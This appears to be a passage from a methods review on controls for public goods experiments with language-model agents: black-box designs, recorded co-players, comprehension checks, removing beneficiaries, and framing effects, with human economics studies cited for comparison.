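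Programs avoid the problem because their random numbers don't depend on what the agent does. Burton-Chellew and West list several other advantages of using them with people. Each participant counts as an independent data point, the learning environment stays constant, and the experimenter can program the co-players to behave however a hypothesis requires. With models, programs also save computation, since a four-player game needs one model call per round instead of four. Programs suit an experimenter who wants to know how a model learns, but they are less suitable for a direct comparison with the open game, where contributions usually drift over the rounds.

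Recordings are the best choice for that comparison. The experimenter first runs the open game and stores every contribution. A new agent facing the box then replaces one of the players. In each round, the program adds the new agent's input to the other three players' recorded contributions for that round and multiplies the total by *m*. Every player in the open game then has a counterpart that faced the same payoff function in the same round, so the experimenter can compare them in pairs.

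However, a recording cannot react, whereas in the open game even a selfish agent may contribute in the hope that the others will respond. The experimenter can remove this difference by having the co-players in the open game commit to all their contributions before it starts, and telling the agent this. The agent's contributions then still benefit the co-players but cannot influence what they contribute.

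### Choosing settings in which an agent can learn

A black box is informative only if an agent could discover from its payoffs that putting in coins loses money. How easily it can do so depends on the correlation between its own inputs and its own payoffs. When the *n* players' inputs vary independently, with the same variance *s*², an agent with input *x* earns

payoff = *e* − (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × (sum of the others' inputs)

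The covariance between its input and its payoff is −(1 − *m*) × *s*², because the others' inputs are unrelated to its own. The variance of its payoff is the sum of a part from its own input, (1 − *m*)² × *s*², and a part from the *n* − 1 others, *m*² × (*n* − 1) × *s*². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels *s*² and gives

correlation = −(1 − *m*) / √((1 − *m*)² + *m*² × (*n* − 1))

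A value near −1 means that the agent's own choices account for most of the change in its earnings, while a value near 0 means that the other players' choices do. The same algebra shows roughly how long a game should be. If an agent varies its inputs, a straight line fitted to its record will have a slope about two standard errors below zero after 2 + 4 × *m*² × (*n* − 1) / (1 − *m*)² rounds.

| Players | *m* | Cost of each coin | Correlation | Rounds needed |
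|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.73 | about 6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.65 | about 7 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.41 | about 22 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.17 | about 130 |

A game of 16 rounds with three or four players and *m* = 0.4 should therefore give a capable model enough evidence. With three players and *m* = 0.8, a model could put in half its coins for all 16 rounds without obvious error. The number of rounds isn't a strict requirement, since learners can drift in the right direction on weaker evidence. People facing the computerised box with three players and *m* = 0.8 had cut their inputs noticeably after 40 rounds.

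For their comparison of published games, Burton-Chellew and West used a simpler measure that they call influence, which is the share of a player's possible payoff range that lies under the player's own control:

influence = (1 − *m*) / ((1 − *m*) + *m* × (*n* − 1))

Influence is 0.43 for three players with *m* = 0.4, 0.12 for twelve players with *m* = 0.4, and 0.11 for three players with *m* = 0.8. By this measure the two harder settings are almost equally hard, but by the correlation the twelve-player game is considerably easier. The measures disagree because influence uses the full payoff range, which includes cases where all eleven co-players contribute everything or nothing, while the correlation reflects independent choices, which partly cancel out. Across the 237 published games, correlations that Burton-Chellew and West simulated with randomly playing groupmates explained the decline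 in contributions better than influence did. But in their own black boxes, people's contributions ended at about the same level in both harder settings, as influence would suggest. An experimenter can avoid choosing between the measures by starting with three or four players and a low *m*.

The formula also assumes that the agent varies its input. An agent that puts in 10 coins every round sees its earnings change but learns nothing about the slope. Five of the 216 people in the 2021 experiment put in the same amount every time. Models may do this more often, since Saponara and colleagues found them much more deterministic than people in the Centipede Game. One remedy is to assign the inputs for the first few rounds, for example 0, 20, 5 and 15 coins, and let the agent choose after that. The experimenter should disclose in the prompt that these inputs were assigned, and should begin the open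 game in the same way.

### Returning the payoffs

Each line of the record in the sample prompt gives the agent much the same information that Burton-Chellew and West showed people after each round. People remember earlier rounds imperfectly, but the model has an exact record of every round. A model may therefore learn faster than people from the same payoffs, so the rate at which human contributions decline is not a safe benchmark for models.

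With *m* = 0.4, most payouts are not whole numbers. For example, if the three co-players put in 25 coins between them and the agent puts in 8, the payout is 13.2. Rounding to the nearest coin can change a payout by up to 0.4 coins, not much less than the 0.6 coins the agent loses on each coin it puts in. But exact payouts are always multiples of 0.4, so a model that divides a payout by 0.4 and subtracts its own input will always get a whole number, which is the total put in by the other three. A strong model might notice this and reason about where the number comes from. Exact payouts are probably still better, because the experimenter can look for this inference in the model's reasoning, while rounding distorts the payoffs in every round.

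### Checking what the model thought it was doing

An experimenter can ask a model what the experiment was about and whether there was a best number to put in, as Burton-Chellew and West asked people. The experimenter should leave until last the question of whether other agents might have affected the payout, because it suggests the answer.

These checks are easier in one respect with models than with people, who would remember the questions. After any round, the experimenter can copy the record of the game, use the copy to ask the model the questions, and discard the replies. The original game then continues as if nobody had asked.

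A model that is asked about hidden agents may say yes because the question implies they exist. To find out how often this happens, the experimenter can ask the same question after a game in which a lottery really did set the varying part of the payout. If models suspect other agents in 12% of lottery games and 14% of games with recorded co-players, the disguise is working about as well as it can. If the second figure were 60%, models would be inferring from the payoffs that other players were involved.

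The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* uses a prompt that requires a reason of at most 12 words with every contribution, which would let an experimenter see when an agent begins to suspect something. Having to give a reason may change the choice, so the requirement should be the same in both conditions.

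### When a model recognises the game

Models are very good at recognising the open game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. It gave the instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer what each simulation was for. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall, and in 91.2% of cases for simulations of public goods and shared resources. An earlier pilot with older models found an overall rate of 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so newer models may not be the only reason for the increase.

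This creates a problem for any comparison with a black box. A model that recognises a public goods game may copy the usual human pattern of contributing about half of the endowment at first. The black box gives it no such pattern to copy, so its inputs would be lower than its contributions in the open game, even if it had no concern for the other players in either condition.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They were responding to an experiment in which pairs of model agents earned points for choosing the same name, and whole populations of agents ended up sharing one. Barrie and Törnberg gave the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any theory in social science. Most of the models identified a coordination game and correctly answered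 that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the apparent emergence of a convention could simply reflect the models' training data. They doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because a model can still recognise its structure.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their experimental results in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointing out that a model can recognise a game without acting on what it remembers about it. If every agent had followed the advice the models gave when asked, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed on one. Small groups of agents that were committed to a different name also overturned an established convention, which should not happen if the agents were acting on what they remembered.

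These arguments are good for that experiment but apply poorly to public goods games. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game in which no name is better than another, so that an agent could not use prior knowledge to pick one. They contrast it with games that have a clearly optimal strategy or a well-known human result, and the public goods game has both. They also mention informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse. Most of the models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

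A black box disguises the game more than new symbols do, because its prompt leaves out the group and the payoff rule, which are what a model would recognise. Flint Ashery and colleagues provide a little evidence that a group left out of the prompt can go undetected. When they asked several models whether the game involved a single partner or a whole population, every answer was a single partner, although the real experiment had used a population. However, their prompt described a game between two players, so little in it pointed to a population.

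A model may treat the box as a different kind of problem, such as a slot machine or a textbook exercise in learning which option pays best. The standard solutions to such problems usually begin with exploration, so a model that applies one will vary the amounts it puts in during the early rounds for reasons unrelated to generosity or confusion. The model's answer to the question about what the task was for should reveal this, and an experimenter can then give less weight to the early rounds.

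### What a model assumes when the prompt leaves something out

People in a laboratory experiment bring their own circumstances, and random assignment keeps these from differing systematically between conditions. A model has only the prompt and its training, so if the prompt omits a detail, the model may fill it in, and what it fills in may change with the condition.

Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrate this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, and varied the price from zero to twice the normal level. When the price was higher, the model gave higher answers for what it had paid last time and what a competing product cost. An experiment that changes only the price is supposed to hold both of these constant. The model also, implausibly, bought most at intermediate prices. Among 991 people who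 took a similar survey, demand fell steadily as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. When a prompt gives a price, an experimenter could have set it at random, or a customer could have come across it in a shop. In a shop, a high price is a sign of other things, such as an expensive neighbourhood or a better product. The correct answer differs between the two cases, so no model, however capable, can be right about both from the same prompt. Since models learn mostly from ordinary observations of the world, they may well answer as if the price came from a shop.

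The black box leaves out far more than a grocery prompt does. If three players each put in 10 coins, the box pays each of them 12 coins when *m* is 0.4 and 24 when *m* is 0.8. A model might take the higher-paying box for a savings account and the other for a slot machine, and treat them differently, although putting in nothing is the most profitable choice in both. An experimenter who compares several values of *m* could then mistake a change in the setting the model imagines for a difference in learning.

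Filling the gaps in a prompt with more detail can backfire. When Gui and Toubia told simulated customers the price of a competing product, the customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. This rule was much cruder than the one real shoppers follow, and it arose because mentioning the competitor's price made that price too important. Stating in the black-box prompt that nobody else gains from the machine might likewise draw the model's attention to other people, and the statement would be false if the co-players were live.

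Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experiment to the model, including that the price was drawn at random and from what range. This reduced every tested model's error in predicting people's purchases, by between 1% and more than 60%. A black box can adopt only part of this remedy, because a full description of the experiment would reveal the hidden group. The sample prompt states that the agent's choice in a round cannot change the varying part of that round's payout. This rules out one misreading of the record, that a large payout was a reward for the large input it happened to follow.

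The remedy also changes what the experimenter is measuring. In Gui and Toubia's version, the model is an expert who predicts what a customer will do. Saponara and colleagues' blinded prompt made the model a participant and asked for the choice it most preferred, while their unblinded prompt made it an expert and asked which choice a participant would most prefer. They used both prompts to measure social value orientation, the weight someone gives to another person's earnings relative to their own, calculated from six choices between ways of dividing points.

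Most of the eight models gave similar results with either prompt, but GPT-5.4 changed from self-interested to prosocial when predicting a participant's choices, at least with the options in their standard order. Reversing the order of the options lowered scores on average but raised GPT-5.4's. In the Centipede Game, by contrast, the type of prompt mattered less than the model. The size of the effect evidently depends on the task, so an experimenter cannot assume it will be small in a public goods game. A black-box experiment tests the agent's own choices, so both conditions need the participant's version of the prompt. If the open game used the expert's version and the box used the participant's, a model like GPT-5.4 might appear to care about others only because the experimenter had asked it two different questions.

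### What hiding the rule takes away

Hiding the payoff rule as well as the other players matters more for models than for people, because many recent models can use the rule to work out before the first round that contributing loses money.

Suppose a model contributes 2 coins in every round of the open game, but with the black box it starts at 10 and gradually comes down to 2. In the early rounds, it puts more into the box, where nobody else seems to benefit, than into the open game, where others do. This doesn't show that the model dislikes helping, because only the open game told it from the start what each coin cost. With the box, it had to learn the cost as it played.

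For this reason, the later rounds of an easily learned game are the most useful to compare. Suppose another model still contributes 8 coins in the last rounds of the open game but puts only 1 coin into the box, and afterwards names 0 as the best number to put in. By then it has learned that putting coins into the box loses money, so ignorance of that loss can no longer hide a difference between the conditions. The extra 7 coins might reflect concern for the other players, but they might also come from the wording of the open game, what the model remembers about such games, or a misreading of the payoff rule that it could not have made with the box.

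## Keeping the rules known while removing anyone who benefits

In a second kind of asocial control, the player knows the payoff rule and knows that its partners are scripted programs that earn nothing. In the four-player game with *m* = 0.4, each coin the player contributes still costs it 0.6 coins, but nobody receives the 1.2 coins that three human partners would have received in total.

Because the player knows the rule, ignorance of it cannot explain why they contribute more with people than with programs, whereas it could be the explanation with the black box. The comparison also works in a single round, because the player doesn't need to learn the rule by trial and error. But a player may know the rule without seeing what follows from it, or may treat a program as a partner with interests of its own. Economists have argued about both possibilities since the 1990s.

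### From ranked payments to computer partners

*Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion, without using computer partners. Participants played ten rounds in groups of five, with 60 tokens per round and *m* = 0.5. In one condition, Andreoni paid people according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. The five payments always totaled $4, so contributing could no longer make the group richer, but people still had to contribute nothing to rank first.

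Seeing one's rank might change behaviour by itself, so in another condition Andreoni showed people their rank but paid them in the ordinary way.

| Condition | Average contribution | Decisions to contribute something |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44.1% | 72.25% |
| Rank shown, ordinary payment | 22.8% | 56.75% |
| Rank shown, payment by rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni attributed the 25.5% in the last row to confusion and the gap of 31.25 points between the last two rows to kindness. The remaining 15.5 points could be either. He concluded that kindness accounts for about half of all cooperation. But paying players by rank does not remove the beneficiaries, because a player who contributes may drop in rank and so raise someone else's payment. An altruist who contributed for that reason would be counted as confused.

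In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) replaced the other players with computers. Twenty people played in groups of four for ten rounds with *m* = 0.5, and another 32 each played with three computer players. In each round the computers together put in three quarters of what the human groups had averaged. Houser and Kurzban announced this total before each decision and reminded participants that nothing they did could change it.

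People contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with other people and 28.6% when playing with computers. If confusion is the same in both conditions, it accounts for 54% of contributions in the ordinary game. Houser and Kurzban also concluded that falling confusion could explain the whole decline over the rounds, since contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers but only from 62% to 51% with people.

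The same subtraction implies, oddly, that social motives more than doubled in strength during the game, because the gap between the conditions grew from 16 to 37 points. The gap more likely grew because the human groups stayed together for all ten rounds, which gave their members a selfish reason to keep each other cooperating.

*Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) describes a closer match that uses recorded contributions. Each person who plays with programs has a "twin" in an all-human group. The programs repeat the contributions that the twin's groupmates made, and the person, like the twin, sees them only after deciding. A sealed envelope on the desk contains the programs' choices, so the person can check afterwards that they were fixed in advance.

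Ferraro and Vossler used this method with 160 students. According to Cotten and colleagues, contributions averaged 32.5% with people and 16.8% with programs, so confusion again accounted for about half of what people gave. People who played with programs were still contributing 10% in round 25, and most of the drop in their contributions came from copying the programs as the programs gave less. Ferraro and Vossler conclude in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2010) that confusion does not fade with repetition and that confused players take other players' behaviour as a cue.

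This copying makes confusion easy to mistake for a social motive. When Cotten and colleagues raised *m* from 0.4 to 0.8 in groups of four, average contributions rose from 5.2 to 9.9 tokens out of 25 when participants played with people, and from 2.7 to 7.7 when they played with programs. A standard model of altruism fitted to both sets of decisions estimated that participants would give up 5 to 15 cents to raise another person's earnings by a dollar, and 4 to 16 cents to do the same for a program. An experimenter who raises *m* to detect weak concern for others therefore needs the program condition at every value of *m*.

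### The dispute over whether players are confused

In some experiments, players state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their groupmates. Many say they would contribute more when the average is higher, and researchers usually classify them as conditional cooperators who care about fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when their groupmates are computers. Concern for fairness can't easily explain this, so they proposed that the types reflect how well people understand the game.

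In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) responded with two experiments that gave participants more training. Everyone had to answer ten control questions correctly, with feedback, before playing. The mix of types differed between people who played with humans and those who played with computers, and contributions were significantly higher with humans. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contributions people still made with computers came mainly from social norms.

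Much of the disagreement is about how to measure understanding. Wang and colleagues asked participants which contribution would earn them the most in a one-shot game if the rest of the group had contributed 30 units. By this measure, only 2.5% of participants in the first experiment and 4% in the second misunderstood. Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked whether the amount that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute, which it does not. When Wang and colleagues put this question to participants in their second experiment, 74% got it wrong, even though they had passed the training.

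Wang and colleagues argue that the second question has little to do with misunderstanding the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that anyone who understands the game should answer both correctly. They point out that only the second question would reveal a player's mistaken belief that their own contribution can influence what others contribute in the same round, because the first question fixes the others' contribution at 30. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers and behaviour, but with 72 participants they could easily have missed one.

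Strømland and colleagues also cite a much larger experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017). About 40% of its 2,042 participants failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues' own, although they too had passed a quiz, and they behaved differently from those who answered correctly. In a separate criticism, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that without a group that received ordinary instructions, nobody can tell whether the extra training reduced confusion. They recommend a six-question test that also asks what would be best for the group.

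Wang and colleagues answered both criticisms in *Reply to Strømland et al* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, also in 2024. They argue that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

The measured rate of confusion clearly depends on the question.

| What the researchers asked | Participants | Wrong or confused |
|---|---|---|
| The best amount when the others give 30 | Wang and colleagues, after training | 2.5% and 4% |
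| Whether the best amount depends on the others | Wang and colleagues, second experiment | 74% |
| A question similar to the first | Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström | about 40% |
| The best amount for someone who cares only about money | Cotten and colleagues, after the game | 25% |

Asking people whether they understood the task is even less demanding. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported that they had not fully understood it.

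The 74% figure makes it hard to argue that training had eliminated confusion, but Wang and colleagues' other main result does not depend on that. People with the same training contributed more when their partners were human, and confusion can explain this only if human partners make people more confused. Houser and Kurzban had found the same kind of gap in 2002. The evidence supports both substantial confusion and an additional contribution that depends on the partners being human.

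Two attempts to remove confusion directly suggest that it plays a smaller role. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* found that telling some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's did not significantly change contributions. Cotten and colleagues ran a classroom pilot whose instructions explained that the game was about voluntary contributions and that giving nothing was perfectly reasonable. All but 3 of the 25 students worked out that contributing nothing would earn them the most, yet contributions started at about 50% and fell only to 40% by round ten. The pilot had no computer partners for comparison, and its mention of a public good may have encouraged giving.

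### Checking a model's understanding

These comprehension questions are easy to give to a language model, and the dispute shows why one question isn't enough. An experimenter can ask for the best contribution when the others put in 0, 30 and 60 coins, and whether the answer depends on the others. The experimenter should also ask what amount would earn the group the most, because a model that gets this wrong might free ride because it has failed to work out that contributing helps anyone.

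The experimenter also needs to ask the model who receives the returns from the pool. A model might correctly answer that contributing nothing earns it the most and that its programmed partners earn nothing, but still contribute 10 coins. It isn't confused about the payoffs in the ordinary sense. It may be following a norm or repeating a familiar answer, as Wang and colleagues suspect of people who contribute when playing with computers. If that habit is equally strong in the open game, subtracting the contributions in one condition from those in the other removes its effect. If the model follows the norm more closely with partners who can benefit, some of the effect will remain in the difference.

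Houser and Kurzban list other reasons why someone who fully understands the game might contribute when playing with computers. Contributions reduce what the experimenter has to pay, so participants might be helping the experimenter, or trying not to look greedy to someone who can see their choices. Similarly, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve study, that training a model to give answers people approve of may lead it to give up points to appear fair or helpful. This effect could remain after the partners are removed, because someone still reads the model's answers.

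### When the partner is another program

Telling human players that the other players are computers implies that nobody else gains, but this doesn't hold for a language model, whose partners in the ordinary game are usually programs too, often copies of itself. The experimenter therefore has to state separately what the partners are and whether they earn anything.

Describing the partner differently can change contributions even if the payoffs stay the same. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds with 10 points per round and *m* = 0.8. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. The second description was false, since GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. Some prompts gave only the rules, while others also told the model to prioritise collective welfare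 or its own payoff.

In the first experiment, the prompts repeated the rules and the partner's identity every round, and the models were asked for their reasoning before each choice. In the second, the instructions were reworded and given only once, and the models were asked only for a number. Both players in a pair got the same kind of instruction. The table shows the average change in contributions, in points out of 10, when the partner had the model's own name.

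| Model | Instruction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Collective | −2.25 | −0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Rules only | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Selfish | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Collective | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rules only | +0.47 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Selfish | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Collective | −1.10 | +0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Rules only | +0.19 | −0.17 |
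| Llama 4 Maverick | Selfish | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | Collective | −2.83 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | Rules only | +0.11 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | Selfish | +2.64 | −0.63 |

When the two players had different instructions, the largest change was 4.2 points. Long and Teplica conclude that the label significantly changes cooperation, and in several pairings it did. But the effect was much smaller in the second experiment, where no average change exceeded 1.3 points, and for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 it sometimes reversed. With the rules alone, the effect never exceeded about half a point. It also reversed in a third experiment, in which four copies of a model actually played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told the other players' name.

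Long and Teplica suspect that models are reacting to the thought of a partner with similar abilities, though the models rarely mentioned this. A model might also expect a copy of itself to choose as it does, which would give it a reason to contribute even if it had no concern for the copy.

All of these partners could benefit, so the experiments do not measure the effect of removing the beneficiary. They do show that a control should avoid relabeling the partners, because calling them "AI agents" in the open game and "fixed scripts" in the control might by itself raise or lower contributions.

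### Three ways to remove the beneficiary

An experimenter can remove the gain to others without changing the player's own payoffs. The designs below use the same four-player game. The prompt either states that the partners' contributions are already fixed at a total of 30 coins or gives the agent an equivalent return. The agent earns 32 − 0.6*c* in every row.

| Condition | What happens to the partners' returns | What changes from the open game |
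|---|---|---|
| Open game | Each partner keeps them | Nothing |
| Partners with a fixed payment | Each partner ends with 40 coins, whatever the agent does | The agent cannot affect their earnings |
| Discarded points | The program deletes them | The partners earn nothing at all |
| Solo account | There are no partners; the account pays 12 coins plus 0.4 for each coin put in | The group disappears |

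Giving partners a fixed payment creates the closest match to the open game. The partners have the same names and make the same contributions, but the agent's contributions don't affect their earnings. An agent may still contribute because its partners did or because contributing seems polite, so this condition measures how much it gives for such reasons.

Discarding the points is simple to explain and closer to the experiments with computer partners, but a sentence about deleting points is conspicuous. A model may contribute less because the prompt emphasizes waste, much as mentioning a competitor's price made Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers follow a crude rule.

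The solo account removes the group completely and is the closest equivalent to a black box with a published rule. But it also changes most of the wording. "Put coins into an account" sounds like an investment, and a model may treat the task as an arithmetic exercise whose answer is zero.

Suppose a model contributes 12 coins in the open game, 11 when its partners receive a fixed payment, 5 when the program discards the points, and 3 to the solo account. An experimenter who ran only the open game and the solo account might attribute the whole 9-coin difference to concern for others. The fixed-payment condition shows that only 1 coin depended on whether the partners gained. Most of the other 8 came from having partners who earn something, even though the model couldn't change how much.

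### Whether a point benefits another model

All of these designs assume that someone else benefits from contributions in the open game. This is true in experiments with people, because the experimenter pays the other participants. When the partner is a language model, the program adds a number to a record, and the partner may see that number in its next prompt. Nobody uses the number after the last round. A model that knows this could keep all its coins even if it cares about others.

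The same is true of the agent's own points. The agent could not have spent the points it gives up, so both the cost and the benefit of a contribution exist only within the game. An experimenter can still test whether the model acts like someone who values those points, and how it weighs its own against another player's. The result then describes how the model plays a role with stated payoffs. The experimenter would need further evidence to conclude that the model would give up something that matters outside the game.

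The experimenter could make the benefit real by paying people or charities, for example by giving a charity one cent for every point in the partners' accounts. But if the agent's own points are still worth nothing, it gives up nothing by contributing, and even a small concern for the charity is a reason to contribute everything. The experimenter would also have to attach something of value to the agent's account, such as the money of a user on whose behalf the model is playing. Contributing would then spend the user's money on strangers, so the game would test how the model balances loyalty to a user against other people's interests, which is worth studying but is a different question.

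Payments also introduce a new cue. A model may give to a charity because its training has made charitable answers likely, regardless of how much the charity receives. To check this, an experimenter can keep the charity in the prompt but pay it a fixed amount, as with the partners above. Telling the model about a payment does little unless the model believes it, and the model cannot check afterwards that the payment was made. The experimenter can at least make the statement true and use the same assurance in every condition.

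### Giving that disappears although someone still benefits

Cook and colleagues' experiments show how easily a change of setting can be mistaken for the removal of a beneficiary. They used a version of the dictator game rather than a public goods game. Player A proposes what share of a pot to give to Player B. If B accepts, they divide the pot that way. If B refuses, A keeps all of it. Because A loses nothing when B refuses, a selfish player should offer nothing.

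Most of the open-weight models that Cook and colleagues tested offered close to half. The main exceptions were Gemma 3, which offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little. The researchers fitted a model of inequality aversion to the offers and, in nearly every case where they could estimate the aversion, found it stronger than is typical of people.

They then disguised the game's social setting, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. The trader loses the discount if the buyer accepts and receives the full value if the buyer refuses. Offers moved towards zero as the prompts made the parties more anonymous and the division of money more abstract. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions.

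The buyer gains from a discount just as Player B gains from a share of the pot, so the masked version still had a beneficiary even though the choice no longer looked like giving. A solo account that reads like a financial product could also stop a contribution in a public goods game from looking like giving. Low contributions to that account would then be weak evidence of whether the model had responded to other players' gains.

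The role in the prompt mattered too. Mistral Small 3.1 offered close to nothing when advising Player A, but over 40% of the pot when given a third-person description of the game and asked to act as Player A. It is hard to explain both offers with one preference. Cotten and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about the fitted estimates, since a similar exercise found "altruism" towards programs.

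Some offers also look like mistakes. Phi 4, a model from Microsoft, justified giving 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. That would justify generosity in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in Cook and colleagues' game a refusal would have given Phi 4 the entire pot. The model seems to have applied a well-known result to the wrong game, and a comprehension question about what happens after a refusal might have revealed the error. Cook and colleagues' reading of the models' reasoning suggests that masking worked partly by steering the models away from this literature, so offers may have fallen because the models stopped making such mistakes.

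### Removing the hope of a return

In a repeated game, players may contribute because they hope others will give back in later rounds, and removing the beneficiaries often removes this motive too. Programs with fixed scripts cannot respond to contributions, so a purely selfish player might contribute with live partners and stop with programs, which would look like concern for others.

Even a small response from the other players can make this profitable. In the four-player game with *m* = 0.4, a player recovers its loss on an extra coin if the other three each contribute half a coin more in the next round. In Long and Teplica's two-player game, a player loses only 0.2 points by contributing an extra point, so its partner has to contribute just a quarter of a point more in the next round. Llama 4 Maverick contributed much less towards the end of those games, as one would expect if it had been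 contributing for the sake of later rounds.

A single round removes this motive. It is also easy to repeat with models, because an experimenter can make hundreds of independent calls. The prompt has to state that there will be no further rounds, or a model may play as if the game continues. But a single round cannot show how contributions change with experience.

Changing partners after every round allows a longer game. Andreoni drew new groups of five from the 20 people in a room, so that nobody could build a reputation with a particular group. This weakens the motive to build a reputation but doesn't remove it, since the same people may meet again. Houser and Kurzban cite experiments in which changing partners raised people's contributions, lowered them or made no difference. With models, an experimenter can guarantee that partners never meet twice by starting each partner with an empty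 record.

In a game of any length, the partners can also commit to all their contributions in advance, as in the comparison with a replayed black box. If they make the same contributions in both conditions, a selfish agent that understands the arrangement has the same reason to contribute nothing in both.

The agent has to believe that its partners' contributions are fixed. Houser and Kurzban reminded people of this every round, but frequent reminders may be a mistake with models. When Long and Teplica repeated the rules and the partner's name each round, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes looked for a hidden meaning, and in one game it complained of a seventh reminder with "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". Reminders came up in only 41 of 18,000 rounds, but a single clear statement at the start would avoid such remarks. The experimenter can then ask, in a separate copy of the conversation,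 whether anything the agent does could change what its partners contribute.

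## Separating the effect of wording

An experimenter who removes the beneficiaries from a game must also rewrite the prompt, and the new wording can change how much a model contributes even if its contributions do not depend on who benefits. Framing is any change of wording or presentation that leaves the payoffs unchanged. At least seven parts of a public goods prompt can vary in this way.

| What varies | One version | Another version |
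|---|---|---|
| Name of the game | "Teamwork Game" | "Taxation Game" |
| Names of the actions | Contribute or keep | Option A or Option B |
| Moral language | Cooperate or defect | Cooperate fairly or exploit |
| Stated goal | None | Maximise your total points |
| Persona | "You are cooperative." | "You are selfish." |
| Payoff scale | 20 coins | 2,000 coins |
| Language | English | Vietnamese |

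Some rewrites also change what the reader knows. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two descriptions of a voting game, which Wang and Zhang treat as logically equivalent. Option A is always safe, while people who choose option B die unless about half of the voters choose it too. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first description and 68.8% with the second. But only the first description states that anyone who chooses A will survive. Readers of the second have to infer it, which may explain some of the gap. Before comparing two wordings, an experimenter should check that a reader could calculate every player's payoff from either one.

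### Stated goals and neutral prompts

In a single round, an agent instructed to maximise its own points, as in *CoopEval*, should contribute nothing. If it contributes anyway, it may have miscalculated. An instruction to maximise the group's total makes a full contribution the correct answer. In both cases, contributions reveal little about what the agent would do without the instruction.

A persona can have much the same effect. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o contributed in at most about 2% of decisions when the prompt gave them a selfish personality.

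A neutral prompt sets no goal, assigns no personality and uses plain words such as "put in" and "keep". This stops the experimenter from dictating the answer, but the model may still fill in a goal, as it does with other details a prompt leaves out.

Removing the story does not make a prompt neutral either. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which covers several games, adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios made models more self-interested. One of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. When the prompts for 490 Prisoner's Dilemma games contained only the payoffs, the vast majority of models defected. A bare list of payoffs looks like a textbook exercise, so models may well give the textbook answer, which is to defect.

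### Names and moral language

In a 2014 experiment with 100 people, participants contributed 60% of their endowment on average when a public goods game was called the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when the same game was called the "Taxation Game". *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini in ten single-round games. Each game had four players with $20 each and a multiplier of 1.6, which gives *m* = 0.4. Two players' private instructions used one name and the other two players' used the other. Contributions averaged significantly more than 60% under "Teamwork" and significantly less than 40% under "Taxation", so the names affected the model in the same direction as people, and probably more strongly.

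They also tried phrases from an experiment on a different game. Players who read lines such as "we are family" contributed about 65%, and those who read lines such as "I want to profit" contributed about 30%. The friendly phrases always went to Alice and Bob, who moved first, and the selfish ones to Casey and David. Names and turn order could therefore have contributed to the gap, though they are unlikely to explain all of it.

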